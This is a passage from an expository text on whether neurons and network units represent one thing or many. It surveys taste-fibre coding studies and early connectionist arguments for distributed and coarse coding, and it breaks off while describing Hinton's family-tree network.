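If fibre A fires 20 spikes a second, the cause could be quinine at standard strength, acid at double strength or salt at two-thirds strength. The firing rate of fibre B or C alone is just as ambiguous. But if A, B and C fire at 20, 60 and 40 spikes a second, their ratio is 1:3:2. Of the three substances, only acid produces that ratio, and it does so at any concentration.

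Two of the fibres would be enough for this if the rat only ever tasted pure substances, but mixtures require the third. Suppose A fires at 50 and B at 30. The rat could be tasting salt and quinine together, each at standard strength, or quinine at 2.4 times standard strength with acid at 0.2 times. Fibre C distinguishes the two mixtures, because it fires at 40 for the first and 76 for the second. Real fibres are noisier. When Wu and colleagues gave a neuron the same taste repeatedly, the standard deviation of its responses was about 23 percent of their mean, so a brain that used such a code would have to compare many more than three fibres.

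Later cells can use the pattern only if they receive A, B and C separately, so even this code needs fibres with fixed identities. That may be why writers disagree about how to classify colour vision. Gross calls Thomas Young's three-receptor theory the first modern labelled-line theory of vision, whereas Mollon, like Wu and colleagues, uses the same three receptors to illustrate pattern coding. Each receptor type has its own identity but does not represent a particular colour.

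Some behavioural evidence supports across-fibre coding. Mollon cites experiments in which the substances that animals found hardest to tell apart also produced similar patterns in the chorda tympani. In others, the pattern for sodium saccharin, a sweetener, came to resemble those for salt and quinine as the concentration increased, and people also report that the taste of some substances changes with strength. Mollon calls both findings suggestive, but they would also be expected if separate fibres signalled sweet and bitter and strong saccharin excited both kinds.

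### The labelled-line reply

*The neural processing of taste* defines a strict labelled-line theory as one in which a taste neuron signals the presence of one particular quality by firing and its absence by staying silent. Pfaffmann's fibres seem to rule this out, but the theory's defenders noted that most fibres respond much more strongly to one quality than to the others. They classified fibres by their best stimulus, as "sweet-best", "salt-best" and so on, and treated the weaker responses as unimportant.

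The sorting only makes sense if fibres fall into natural groups. Marion Frank and Pfaffmann argued against this in 1969, proposing that sensitivities to four tastes were distributed randomly among fibres. On this view, a fibre's response to salt does not predict whether it also responds to acid. Mollon, who reproduced the responses of fifty rat fibres from another laboratory, thought the distribution was not entirely random. In rats and hamsters, fibres that responded well to hydrochloric acid also tended to respond well to quinine and to cooling of the tongue. In hamsters, fibres sensitive to sugar tended to be sensitive to warming and insensitive to salt.

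*The organization of taste sensibilities in hamster* (1988) reported a statistical analysis of how 40 fibres responded to 13 solutions. The fibres fell into three classes. One was selective for sweeteners and another for sodium salts, roughly as the labelled-line theory predicts. The third responded to salts, acids and other compounds, so it is difficult to name a single taste for it, although it may still be a real class.

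### Imaging the taste ganglion

Until recently, physiologists recorded from taste fibres one at a time, and a laboratory might take months to record fifty. In 2015 two laboratories published images of many taste neurons at once in living mice. Both looked at the geniculate ganglion, a cluster of cell bodies whose fibres run to the taste buds of the palate and the front of the tongue. The neurons contained a protein that glows more brightly when calcium rises inside a firing cell, so the experimenters could wash solutions over the tongue and see which cells responded.

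Barretto, Gillis-Smith and colleagues, in *The neural representation of taste quality at the periphery*, used a lens one millimetre wide to reach the ganglion, which lies about four millimetres below the surface. Of the 971 neurons in their full table, 661 (68 percent) responded to only one of the five tastes. That share rises to 73 percent in the article's summary figures, which leave out every combination of tastes found in fewer than 1 percent of the cells. The 67 neurons left out all responded to at least two tastes.

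By far the largest group of the other neurons, 125 cells, responded to bitter and sour. Barretto and colleagues asked whether these neurons receive input from two kinds of receptor cell on the tongue or from one kind that acid also excites. They used mice in which a toxin stopped the sour receptor cells from passing on signals. As expected, they no longer found neurons that responded only to sour, but the bitter-sour neurons still responded to both. When they blocked the bitter receptor cells with a drug, the bitter-sour neurons lost both responses. So these neurons are connected to bitter receptor cells, and strong acid activates those cells too. If we count them as bitter neurons, 81 percent of the neurons in the sample have a single input.

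The bitter-sour neuron is a real example of something like the hypothetical grandmother cell that also happens to respond to a teapot. The experiment shows that a neuron can respond to two things because of a property of the stimuli, without combining two separate messages.

Wu and colleagues came to the opposite conclusion about the code. With weak solutions, 28 percent of 101 neurons responded to more than one taste. In another sample, tested with solutions two to four times as strong, 51 percent of 155 neurons did. They then tested 61 neurons with both weak and strong solutions. Of the 41 that responded to both strengths, only six responded to the same tastes each time, and 35 responded to more tastes when the solutions were strong. Of all 61, 69 percent responded to at least two tastes at one strength or the other.

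They also measured breadth with an index that accounts for the size of each response: H = −K Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, where pᵢ is the share of a neuron's total response evoked by taste i, and K sets the maximum at 1. A neuron that responds to only one taste has H = 0, and one that responds equally to all of them has H = 1. For the three tastes in the example above, fibres A, B and C each have an H of about 0.92. The mouse neurons averaged 0.12 with weak solutions and 0.23 with stronger ones. So even the neurons that Wu and colleagues use as evidence against labelled lines are much more selective than the textbook fibres of across-fibre theory.

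Some of the broadening may come from how experimenters count responses. Wu and colleagues counted a response if the brightness rose by more than three standard deviations of its baseline. Suppose a neuron always responds five times as strongly to salt as to acid. With weak solutions, its response to acid falls below the threshold, so it appears to respond only to salt. With stronger solutions, both responses pass the threshold and the neuron appears broadly tuned, although the ratio hasn't changed. This effect doesn't easily explain why ten of the 61 neurons changed their best stimulus or acquired more than one as the concentration increased. Such neurons are hard to classify by best stimulus.

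The defenders of labelled lines also have a chemical explanation for this. Saccharin excites only sweet receptor cells at low concentrations but also bitter ones at high concentrations, which Barretto and colleagues believe causes its bitter aftertaste. If strong solutions are less pure stimuli, the neurons' responses may quite accurately reflect which receptor cells are active. Wu and colleagues note, however, that sugar tastes sweet at any strength and that animals discriminate tastes better when the solutions are stronger, which would be odd if the extra responses only caused confusion.

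The two data sets agree more than their conclusions do, as *Recent advances in taste transduction and signaling* also points out. Wu and colleagues found it puzzling that Barretto and colleagues had seen so few broadly tuned neurons with solutions at least as strong as Wu's. The sugar, acid and bitter solutions were that strong, but Barretto and colleagues used salt at 60 millimoles per litre, the same as in Wu and colleagues' weak series and about a quarter of the concentration in their stronger one. Salt-only neurons were the largest group in Barretto and colleagues' sample, so the difference in salt concentration may explain at least part of the disagreement.

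Work on primates favours the labelled-line side. *Neuroscience of taste* presents unpublished recordings from 20 fibres, five from each of four best-stimulus types, at four concentrations of seven substances. Each type kept responding to its own taste quality, even where the strongest solution was 100 times as concentrated as the weakest. However, the graph shows averages over five fibres, which can hide a single fibre that behaves differently. Taste fibres may also differ between mice and primates.

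Recordings and images cannot show how the rest of the brain uses a neuron's activity, so a full test of labelled lines has to interfere with the system. The laboratory of Charles Zuker, one of Barretto's co-authors, bred mice in which bitter neurons responded to sweet substances or the reverse. It also changed mice's behaviour by manipulating the cortical areas for sweet and bitter, with nothing on the tongue. Zuker Lab writes that the miswired mice "proved" that taste uses labelled lines. The experiments are strong evidence that sweet and bitter have their own pathways. They do not show that every neuron in the ganglion belongs to one pathway, and they tested the two tastes that an animal has most reason to keep apart.

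### How the tastes combine

In *Narrowly and Broadly Tuned Peripheral Gustatory Neurons Cooperate*, Huang and Krimm (2026) imaged 280 neurons in the same ganglion at intermediate concentrations. Of these, 47 percent responded to only one of five tastes and 53 percent to more than one, close to the figures from Wu and colleagues. Among the broadly tuned neurons, 94 responded to two tastes, 43 to three, eight to four, and four to all five.

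Huang and Krimm also tested whether the number of best-stimulus classes depends on the solutions used, and found that it partly does. With five solutions, a clustering program sorted the neurons into five groups, which seems to support the idea of five basic tastes. When they analysed neurons tested with two more solutions, ammonium chloride and sodium acetate, the program found six groups. Ammonium chloride got its own group, but sodium acetate did not separate from ordinary salt, so adding a solution does not always add a class.

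A different analysis, which looked for the main ways responses vary together, gave the same three categories with five solutions as with seven. Sugar and umami formed one category, acid, bitter substances and ammonium chloride formed a second, and the sodium salts formed a third. Mice like the first category and avoid the second. Huang and Krimm suggest that these neurons may mainly signal what a substance means for the animal, such as food or danger, rather than a taste quality in the human sense. A neuron that responds to both quinine and acid, which counts as broadly tuned when tastes are classified by quality, would then have a single meaning, roughly "do not swallow". About 13 percent of the neurons responded to two tastes within the same category.

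The other 40 percent of the neurons responded to tastes from different categories, such as sugar and acid. Huang and Krimm found that these neurons respond differently to mixtures. When a neuron responded to both sugar and acid, its response to a mixture of the two was much smaller than the sum of its separate responses. The same was true with weaker sugar, which makes it less likely that the neurons had simply reached their maximum response. The effect was smaller in mice that lacked the receptor cells for sweet, bitter and umami, which suggests that two kinds of receptor cell normally converge on these neurons. Such neurons would complicate the three-fibre example, where responses to a mixture add up. Barretto and colleagues had found that responses to mixtures did roughly add up, but hardly any of the neurons in their mixture tests responded to both ingredients.

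Huang and Krimm propose that neurons of this kind signal intensity or the chemical context of a taste. A neuron that signalled only intensity would have a single meaning, but it should respond to any strong taste, and very few neurons responded to four or five. Neurons may also distinguish tastes by the timing of their spikes, and *Survey of temporal coding of sensory information* finds strong evidence that timing carries information about taste. A neuron could fire the same number of spikes to sugar and to acid but in different rhythms, which later cells could in principle tell apart. Calcium imaging is too slow to detect these rhythms, so a neuron that looks ambiguous in these experiments may give the brain more specific information than they show.

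### Unrelated, or only combined?

Whether any taste neuron is polysemantic depends on whether sugar and acid, or acid and cold, have anything in common. The fibres that responded to both acid and cooling are perhaps the best candidates among the early recordings, because the two stimuli belong to different senses. But responses to acid and cold tended to occur together across the fibres of two species, which suggests a common cause in the receptors or their connections. The ResNet50 unit that responded to both lipstick and wild boars looks much more like an isolated case.

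The mouse neurons show a similar regularity. In Barretto and colleagues' table, 125 neurons responded only to bitter and sour, but just 12 responded only to bitter and salt, even though more neurons responded to salt alone than to sour alone. If neurons combined tastes at random, the counts for the two pairs should be much closer. Convergence and chemical overlap explain the common pairs well enough. The 67 neurons that Barretto and colleagues left out of their summary look more arbitrary, as they are spread over 16 rare combinations, such as sweet, salty and umami. Some of these neurons may really receive mixed inputs, and others may be measurement errors.

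Five tastes are also too few to settle the question. A neuron that responds to two of them responds to 40 percent of the list, and almost any pair from so short a list can seem either related or unrelated. Wu and colleagues note that neurons further along the pathway, in the hindbrain and the cortex, respond to even more tastes than the fibres from the tongue do. This counts against a strict labelled-line theory, which predicts that the lines stay separate along the whole pathway, but broader responses to the same five tastes are to be expected if signals simply converge.

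## Why did connectionists expect each unit to serve many concepts?

By the 1980s, some psychologists and computer scientists were asking how to build a memory from simple units that resemble neurons. They became known as connectionists because their networks store knowledge in the strengths of the connections between units. Many of them concluded that each unit should help to represent many things. Jerome Feldman, whom McClelland (1988) credits with the term "connectionist", was one of the main critics of that conclusion.

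Geoffrey Hinton, James McClelland and David Rumelhart made the fullest argument for shared units in the chapter where they defined local and distributed representations. The chapter grew out of a technical report by Hinton and appeared in the two-volume collection *Parallel Distributed Processing* (Rumelhart and McClelland, 1986). Hinton and colleagues assumed that things as different as mental images and sentence structures have separate modules, and that each unit contributes to many patterns only within its module. They therefore did not expect memories to spread over the whole cortex, which makes their theory compatible with the agnosias of Konorski's patients.

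### Memories that share connections

An important forerunner was *Non-Holographic Associative Memory* (1969), by Willshaw, Buneman and Longuet-Higgins in Edinburgh. Some theorists had compared memory to a hologram, in which every part of the photographic plate holds information about the whole image. Willshaw and his colleagues argued that other devices could improve on the features that made holograms attractive. He later wrote that they wanted memories that nervous tissue could implement and that store information in a "nonlocal fashion".

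McClelland describes Willshaw's network in *Resource Requirements of Standard and Programmable Nets*. The network has a set of input units and a set of output units, with a possible connection from every input to every output. Each unit is either on or off. To store a pair of patterns, the network switches on the connection between each active input and each active output. To recall the second pattern, it activates the first. An output unit comes on only if it receives a signal from every active input.

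Suppose the network learns to associate inputs 1 and 2 with outputs a and b, and then inputs 2 and 3 with outputs b and c. When inputs 1 and 2 come on again, a and b each receive two signals but c receives only one. Only a and b respond, even though input 2 belongs to both memories.

Errors begin when too many connections are on. If each pattern activates m of n units, storing one pair of patterns turns on m² of the n² connections. After r random pairs, the probability that a given connection is on is P = 1 − (1 − m²/n²)^r. A wrong output unit comes on only if all m of its connections from the active inputs are on, which has probability P^m. With 1,000 input units, 1,000 output units and ten active units in each pattern, the network can store about 7,000 pairs, turning on about half its connections, before recall produces an average of one wrong output unit.

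A local code with one input unit for each pair could store only 1,000 pairs. In Willshaw's network, each input unit is active in about 70 of the 7,000 patterns. Since the patterns are random, those 70 are unrelated, and anyone who examined that unit alone would call it polysemantic.

Willshaw's network needs fewer units but more connections than a scheme McClelland compares it with, which puts one extra unit between the inputs and outputs for each pair. For 7,000 pairs, that scheme needs 7,000 extra units but only 140,000 connections, compared with a million in Willshaw's network. However, each extra unit needs exactly the right connections, and the designer does not know in advance which pairs the network will have to store.

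Real neurons also have fewer connections than Willshaw's network assumes. McClelland calculates that if each unit has only 1,000 outgoing connections, the network can reliably store about 150 pairs, however many units it has. With 10,000 connections per unit, the limit is about 15,000 pairs. Adding layers of relay units could raise the limit to a million pairs, but these layers would occupy about a fifth of the human cortex with 1,000 connections per unit, or 2 percent with 10,000.

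### What chimpanzees teach a network about gorillas

Willshaw's random patterns show how much a network can store, but a network that uses them cannot apply what it has learned to anything new. Hinton addressed this in 1981 with a model of semantic networks, diagrams in which points stand for concepts and labelled links stand for the relations between them. He represented each concept as a pattern of activity over a whole group of units, rather than taking the obvious approach of giving each concept its own unit. The model had one group for the agent of a fact, one for the relation and one for the object of the relation. To store "chimpanzees like onions", the network associated the chimpanzee pattern in the agent group with the onion pattern in the object group. The pattern for "like" controlled how the two groups affected each other.

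Hinton and colleagues use the same fact to explain generalisation. Someone who learns that chimpanzees like onions will probably think it more likely that gorillas do too. A network makes this inference automatically if it represents the two apes with similar patterns of activity, because changing the connections from one pattern also changes the effects of the other.

For example, suppose that units A and B are active for every ape, C only for chimpanzees, D only for gorillas and E only for gibbons. All their connections to a unit for "likes onions" start at zero. When the network learns that chimpanzees like onions, it raises the connections from A, B and C by 1. A chimpanzee now gives the onion unit an input of 3 and a gorilla an input of 2, although the network has not been trained on whether gorillas like onions. If it then learns that gibbons dislike onions, it might lower the connections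 from A, B and E by 0.5. The input from gorillas then falls to 1 and the input from chimpanzees to 2. With more such corrections, the onion unit's input comes to depend mainly on C, which distinguishes chimpanzees from other apes.

If each species had its own unit, learning the fact about chimpanzees would not affect what the network infers about gorillas unless the designer added another mechanism. A common one is spreading activation, in which each active unit partly activates units for similar concepts. Hinton and colleagues admit that such a system is hard to distinguish clearly from a distributed one, since each concept activates many units in both.

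Shared patterns also help a network recall something from a partial description. Hinton and colleagues note that many people can quickly name someone who fits the description "an actor, intelligent, a politician", even though one of the clues may be wrong. They propose that the clues activate part of a pattern and the connections between units complete it. The network rebuilds the pattern from connections that many other patterns also use, instead of keeping a copy while the pattern is inactive, so it may produce a plausible memory of something that never happened. Hinton and colleagues point out that people do this too.

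Hinton's *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts* (1986), which introduced a network that learned family trees, also gives automatic generalisation as the main advantage of distributed representations. But this explains only why related things should share units. Chimpanzees, gorillas and gibbons have an obvious property in common that a shared unit could represent. If chimpanzees shared units with teapots instead, a network that learned that chimpanzees like onions would wrongly generalise this to teapots.

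### No spare unit for a new concept

The concepts a person will need cannot be known at birth. With local representations, the brain therefore needs some way to determine when a new concept should get its own unit, and then to find an unused unit with suitable connections. Hinton and colleagues calculate how unlikely it is that such a unit exists if adults learn mainly by changing existing connections. In their example, there are a million units, each connected at random to 10,000 others. The probability that a unit is connected to another particular unit is 1 in 100, and to six particular units, 1 in a trillion. Even with a million units to choose from, the chance of finding one connected to all six is 1 in a million.

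Some defenders of local units proposed linking concepts through several layers of intermediate units, which offer far more possible routes. Hinton and colleagues accept that such routes would almost certainly exist, but object that each intermediate unit would then serve a single link, wasting nearly all its other connections.

A distributed network can learn a new concept without a spare unit, by slightly changing many connections so that existing units form a new stable pattern. It can also form the concept gradually, or divide an existing concept into two similar ones. The network still has to find a good pattern, because a random one would require large changes to the connections and damage what the network already knows. The best pattern uses units that already have roughly the right effects. The pattern for "bonobo", for example, should share most of its units with the pattern for "chimpanzee".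 When there are no spare units, each unit therefore comes to serve more concepts, which tend to resemble those it already serves.

### Coarse coding

The chapter's best-known mathematical argument is about how many units a network needs to represent something precisely. Suppose the network has to represent the position of a dot in a square. A local code divides the square into small zones that do not overlap and assigns one unit to each zone. With 1,000 units, it can distinguish about 32 positions along each side.

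Hinton and colleagues compare this with coarse coding, in which units respond to large, overlapping circular zones. They measure accuracy by moving the dot in a straight line across the square and counting how often the set of active units changes, which happens whenever the dot enters or leaves a zone. The line passes through every zone whose centre lies within one radius of it, so these centres fill a strip twice as wide as the radius.

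If the square has sides of length 1 and the 1,000 zones have a radius of 0.05, the strip has an area of about 0.1 and contains about 100 centres. The dot enters and leaves each of those zones, so the code changes about 200 times. Doubling the radius doubles the number of centres in the strip, so the code changes about 400 times. The units together then specify the dot's position more precisely, even though each unit is less precise.

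Many features have more than two dimensions. An edge in three-dimensional space, for instance, may have a position, an orientation and an end point, which makes six dimensions in all. In k dimensions, the strip becomes a cylinder around the line. Its length stays the same, but its cross-section has k − 1 dimensions and grows in proportion to the radius r raised to the power k − 1. For n zones, the accuracy a therefore follows the rule

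a ∝ n × r^(k−1).

Doubling the radius in six dimensions multiplies the accuracy by 2⁵, or 32. In one dimension, the exponent of r is zero, so wider zones do not help. Doubling the number of units doubles the accuracy of a coarse code in any number of dimensions, whereas a local code in six dimensions needs 64 times as many units to double its accuracy.

Hinton's *CSC321 Lecture on Distributed Representations and Coarse Coding* gives a simpler version with squares. A grid of 30 by 30 positions requires 900 units in a local code. A coarse code can instead use three overlapping grids of larger squares. Each square covers three positions by three, and each grid is shifted diagonally by one position from the last. Each grid needs about 100 units, and every position activates a different combination of three squares. The coarse code needs about 300 units in total, a third as many as the local code.

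The saving comes from using each unit more often. A unit that is on half the time carries one bit of information, and one that is on 1 percent of the time carries only about 0.08 bits. Neurons in the visual cortex that respond to complex features often have large receptive fields, which physiologists usually interpreted as a step towards invariance. Hinton and colleagues used the efficiency argument to suggest that large fields may instead help the brain locate a feature accurately. A recording from one neuron cannot distinguish these explanations, because the feature's position is available only from the combined activity of many neurons.

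Coarse coding fails if too many features are present at once. In Hinton's grids, the square covering positions 3 to 5 in both directions might overlap with one covering 2 to 4 and another covering 4 to 6. A dot at (4, 4) activates all three squares. But a dot at (3, 3) activates the first two and a dot at (5, 5) activates the third, so together they make it look as if there were another dot between them. Sullins (1985) describes this ambiguity in *Value Cell Encoding Strategies* and notes that it becomes more likely as points get closer together. As a rule of thumb, Hinton and colleagues recommend zones about as wide as the distance between features that are present at the same time.

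Coarse coding also requires neighbouring features to have similar effects. If later units add up the signals they receive, two nearby dots will produce nearly the same result, because they activate nearly the same units. This works well in a network that moves an eye towards a dot, since the eye should move to almost the same place for both dots. It would work badly for a typewriter, where adjacent keys print unrelated letters.

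Each of these coarse units responds to several values, but those values are neighbours on the same scales. The units are broadly tuned, like the neuron that responds to bars at 25, 40 and 55 degrees. The mathematics of coarse coding therefore gives no reason to expect a unit that responds to both lipstick and wild boars.

### Units for combinations

Using one group of units for a dot's horizontal position and another for its vertical position would take even fewer units. But with two dots, the units would not show which horizontal position goes with which vertical position, the same problem as in Mollon's example of the yellow Volkswagen and the silver Citroën.

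Even with a single dot, later units have the same difficulty picking out combinations as they had with the semi-local code for coloured shapes. Suppose a response unit should fire for a dot at (x₁, y₁) or (x₂, y₂), but not at (x₁, y₂) or (x₂, y₁). The first two cases together require the four connection strengths to add up to more than twice the unit's threshold. The other two cases involve the same four connections but require them to add up to no more than that, so no set of connection strengths can meet both requirements.

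The solution is conjunctive coding, in which some units respond only to combinations of features. Hinton and colleagues illustrate it with strings of three letters: *w* or *l*, then *i* or *e*, then *g* or *r*. Only *wig* and *leg* are words. Separate units for the letters cannot identify them, because *w*, *l*, *i* and *e* each appear in half of the words and half of the non-words. A network with units for *wi*, *le* and *g* can identify the words by accepting any string that activates two of these units. It does not need a separate unit for each word, and the *wi* unit is active for both *wig* and *wir*.

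A conjunctive unit can also respond to several combinations. In *Generalizable Relational Binding from Coarse-coded Distributed Representations*, O'Reilly and Busby consider scenes with two objects that differ in both colour and shape. Six units, one for each of three colours and three shapes, do not show which colour belongs to which shape. Adding one unit that responds to red circles, green squares and blue triangles removes the ambiguity in all such scenes. This unit would look polysemantic because the three objects share neither colour nor shape.

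O'Reilly and Busby also trained a network to answer questions about the positions of two objects on a four-by-four grid. There were 62,400 possible inputs but only 200 hidden units, which are the units between input and output that acquire their roles through training. Many of these units came to respond to combinations of object, location and spatial relation. Others responded to a location whatever the object, or to an object's features whatever the location. After training on about a quarter of the possible inputs, the network correctly answered about 95 percent of questions about familiar objects in new places. This is evidence that units that respond to combinations need not prevent generalisation, although the network probably also benefited from the simpler units.

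### Unrelated words in the same unit

In most of the chapter's examples, the things that share a unit have something in common. The main exception is the connection between a word's spelling and its meaning. Knowing what *cat* and *cot* mean doesn't help a reader guess what *cut* means. Since similar patterns tend to have similar effects, one might expect a distributed code to confuse the three words. Hinton and colleagues chose this case because it seemed to favour local units the most.

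Their network has three layers. Units in the bottom layer represent letters in particular positions, and units in the top layer represent sememes, or elements of meaning, such as "animal" or "clothing". Each unit in the middle layer, called a word-set unit, turns on for any word in a certain set. The set must consist of the words that pass a simple test on their letters, such as "four-letter words that start with HE" or "words with at least two Ts". A set of all words that mean "nice" would not be allowed, because one cannot tell from a word's letters whether it belongs.

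A word-set unit sends a signal to every sememe that occurs in the meaning of any word in its set. A sememe comes on only if it receives a signal from all the active word-set units. Suppose that *cat* activates three of them:

- One responds to *cat*, *cap* and *car*, which start with CA.
- Another responds to *cat*, *hat* and *rat*, which end in AT.
- The last responds to *cat*, *cot* and *cut*, which have C and T at either end.

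The sememe "animal" receives a signal from all three units because *cat* belongs to every set. "Clothing" receives signals from only two, the CA unit because of *cap* and the AT unit because of *hat*, so it stays off. The network therefore correctly represents a cat as an animal and not as clothing.

The correct sememes always come on, so the only possible error is an extra one. Its probability depends on three quantities:

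- *p* is the proportion of words whose meaning contains a given sememe.
- *w* is the number of words that activate each word-set unit.
- *u* is the number of word-set units that each word activates.

Take a sememe that is not part of the correct word's meaning. Each active unit also serves w − 1 other words, and the probability that none of them has the sememe is (1 − p)^(w−1). The unit therefore sends the sememe a false signal with probability 1 − (1 − p)^(w−1). The sememe comes on only if all u active units do so. If the sets are independent, the probability f of a false sememe is

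f = [1 − (1 − p)^(w−1)]^u.

| u: units active for each word | w: words for each unit | p: share of words with the sememe | Words in the vocabulary per word-set unit | f: probability of a false sememe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.07 |
| 5 | 5 | 0.01 | 1 | 0.000000095 |
| 100 | 200 | 0.01 | 2 | 0.0000005 |
| 100 | 400 | 0.01 | 4 | 0.16 |

The first two rows differ only in how common the sememes are. If a fifth of all words share a sememe, the other words in each set often produce false signals, but if only 1 percent do, five units almost never all signal the same wrong sememe. In 2022, researchers used toy models to return to the connection between sparse features and shared units.

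In the third row, each unit serves 200 words and there are twice as many words as word-set units, for example 10,000 words and 5,000 units. If there were 1,000 sememes and each word had ten of them, the network would produce one false sememe for about every 2,000 words. But performance gets worse very quickly beyond this point. With 400 words per unit, each word would activate nearly 160 of the 990 sememes it doesn't have, or about one in six.

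The formula assumes that every word-set unit is connected to all the sememes it needs. Missing connections would require a lower threshold and cause more errors. But the formula also leaves out connections among the sememes and learning that adjusts individual connections, both of which would reduce errors. Hinton and colleagues tested a simulated network that had these two features.

### The trained network

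The simulated network had 30 letter units, 20 word-set units and 30 sememe units, and it learned 20 three-letter words. The experimenters chose each word's meaning at random, giving every sememe a 20 percent chance of belonging to it. The units were stochastic, so a unit's input set only the probability that it came on. This randomness helped the network escape from poor answers before settling on a final one. During learning, the network adjusted its connections so that the patterns it produced by itself came to match the training examples.

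After a long period of learning, the network produced exactly the right meaning 99.9 percent of the time. Under the simple formula, it would have produced an average of 1.7 false sememes per word if each word activated five units and each unit served five words. Learning and the connections among sememes evidently reduced the errors greatly.

Hinton and colleagues then removed one word-set unit at a time. This usually made several words slightly less reliable and did not eliminate any single word. In 10,000 tests with a unit missing, the network made 140 errors. If each word had depended on its own unit, removing a unit would have eliminated one word in 20 and caused about 500 errors, assuming all words were tested equally often.

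In 83 of the 140 errors, the network produced the exact meaning of another word. This cannot be a coincidence, because 30 sememes allow about a billion possible patterns. The connections among sememes pull an imperfect pattern towards a familiar one, sometimes the wrong one. Hinton and colleagues compare this to deep dyslexia, a condition that can follow brain damage, in which a person may see *peach* and say "apricot". People with the condition can seem to have understood the word without being able to say it. In a distributed network, a damaged input can be close enough to the right meaning to produce a similar one, so there is no sharp line between finding a word and failing to find it.

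They also damaged the network by adding noise to every connection of the word-set units, which reduced its accuracy from 99.3 to 64.3 percent. (It started below 99.9 percent because it had less time to settle on each answer.) Retraining then raised its accuracy much faster than the original training had from the same level. When they left a few words out of the retraining, the network also improved on those, even though the pairings of spelling and meaning were random. Every connection helped to store every word, so repairing the connections for some words also repaired them for the others. Hinton and colleagues see this recovery as a sign of a distributed representation, because a network with a separate unit for each word would not show it.

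This network had 20 word-set units for 20 words, enough for each word to have its own unit, yet its units still served many words. A shortage of units therefore cannot be the whole reason for the sharing. The learning procedure rewarded correct answers and did not favour giving each word its own unit.

### What should share a unit?

Hinton and colleagues recommend assigning a unit to a set of items rather than a single item, but only if "membership in the set implies something about membership in other sets". A unit for apes meets this condition, because knowing that an animal is an ape helps predict its size, diet and behaviour. The network can store each prediction as a connection from the ape unit to another unit. A unit that responded to teapots, motorway bridges and poodles would predict almost nothing, and the chapter gives no reason to create one.

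The word-set units depart from this advice. Words that start with HE include *hero*, *herb* and *heap*, and knowing that a word belongs to this set does not help predict its meaning. The network succeeds because the sets have only one word in common and any given sememe is absent from most words. Sharing units here reduces the number needed but does not help with new words, and the chapter says that in such purely arbitrary tasks generalisation only causes interference.

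Even a word-set unit can look more or less polysemantic depending on the test. An experimenter who showed it written words would soon notice that the ones it responded to all started with HE, but one who tested only meanings would find that it responded to heroes, herbs and heaps, with no apparent common property.

The reasons for sharing units therefore predict different kinds of unit. Generalisation and the need to build new concepts from old units both favour units that respond to related things. Coarse coding saves units by making them respond to neighbouring values. The chapter's argument leads to units with unrelated meanings only when a network has to store arbitrary associations, and even then it shows that such units can work but not that a network must have them.

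### The localist reply

Feldman and Ballard set out a general connectionist model in 1982 in which a unit usually stood for one concept or one value of a property. Such a network also processes information in parallel, so a model could be connectionist and have many simple units working together without each unit serving many concepts.

Feldman (1986), in *Neural Representation of Conceptual Knowledge*, rejected two extremes: "punctate" codes, which use one neuron for each concept, and "holographic" codes, in which every concept is a pattern over all the units in a system. He thought the death of neurons, the usual argument against punctate codes, was a weak objection. About 100,000 neurons die every day, but a brain that kept three to five copies of each unit would hardly ever lose a concept. He saw the number of combinations as the real problem. With one unit for each combination, a visual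 system that distinguishes ten values of each of six properties, such as orientation, colour and depth, would need a million units for every point in the image. A million points would need a trillion units, about ten times the number of neurons in the brain.

To reduce this number, Feldman proposed coarse-fine coding, in which each unit is precise about one property and vague about the others. One set of units might divide orientation into ten values but each of the other five properties into only two. This set would need 10 × 2⁵ = 320 units for each point, so six such sets, one for each property, would need 1,920 units instead of a million. Coarse-fine coding can also produce false combinations when two similar objects are present. Sullins found that it performed similarly to ordinary coarse coding and was at most four times as efficient over the range he tested.

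Feldman objected that holographic codes would garble two concepts that had to be active together, as when a person thinks of her grandmother at the White House, because both patterns would use the same units. He also argued that the codes would need too many connections. If a concept has 1,000 units and needs links to 100 others, linking every unit directly would take 100,000 connections, while a single intermediate unit for the concept would reduce that to 1,100. He also saw no obvious way for simple patterns to represent structure, such as the fact that the grandmother has two legs and the left one is slightly shorter.

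Hinton and colleagues had anticipated some of this. They put concepts with different roles in separate groups of units, and they proposed special patterns for an item in a particular role. They also accepted that a network could process only one or very few complex structures at a time, and noted that people have a similar limitation. Feldman replied that passing concepts along one by one would be far too slow. Many tasks take people only a few hundred milliseconds, which leaves time for only about 100 steps by individual neurons. Both sides could be right about different tasks, since recognising a scene is much faster than reasoning about it.

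Feldman was also sceptical of the demonstrations of generalisation. In his view, researchers chose properties already relevant to the task, used them as the units of a distributed code, and then found that the network generalised correctly. This is a fair criticism of the ape example, where someone has to decide that chimpanzees and gorillas share units A and B. It applies less to the spelling network, which learned its own word-set units, but the meanings it learned were random, so it could not generalise to new words.

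Feldman concluded that between 3 and 100 overlapping units represent each concept. He too had considered how a brain might find units for a new concept, and he calculated that the chance of finding a single suitable unit in a random network is practically zero, but the chance of finding a suitable group of about 20 is quite high. He got a similar number from Willshaw's work, which implied that a memory with a million units should use about 20 active units for each concept.

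This brought Feldman closer to Hinton's position than his criticism suggests. His range of 3 to 100 units for each concept does not limit how many concepts each unit serves, which is what a physiologist recording from one neuron needs to know. The word-set code with 100 active units for each word is at the upper end of that range, yet each of its units serves 200 words. Feldman did think that the groups for different concepts should be largely separate, at least when one part of the brain communicates with another, which would rule out so much sharing.

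## What did researchers find inside the first trained networks?

Feldman had complained that researchers chose the properties their units would share and then found that the network generalised correctly. Hinton similarly wrote, in the 1986 paper that introduced his family-tree network, that earlier demonstrations had depended on the experimenter picking similar patterns for similar concepts. His new network had to find the patterns itself, and after training he could look at what each hidden unit responded to, much as a physiologist does with a neuron.

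### The family-tree network

The network learned about two invented families, one English and one Italian, each with 12 people in three generations. The two family trees have the same shape, so every English person has an Italian counterpart. Given a person and one of 12 relationships, such as "father", "wife" or "aunt", the network had to name the relative. Colin has two aunts, so for "Colin" and "aunt" it had to name both. The trees contain 104 such pairs of a person and a relationship, and Hinton used 100 of them for training.

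The input had one unit for each person and one for each relationship, so nothing in it showed that Colin was young or English. The 24 person units fed six hidden units, and the 12 relationship units fed six others. Both groups of six fed a central layer of 12 units, which fed another six, and these fed 24 output units, one for each person. With six hidden units for 24 people, the network could not give each person a separate unit.

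Hinton trained the network with back-propagation. Each unit adds up its weighted inputs to a total x and produces an output y = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which lies between 0 and 1. The error is half the sum of the squared differences between the actual and the desired outputs. The procedure calculates how a small change in each connection would affect the error, then moves every connection a little in the direction that reduces it. For a connection from unit i to an output unit j with desired output dⱼ, the error changes at the rate

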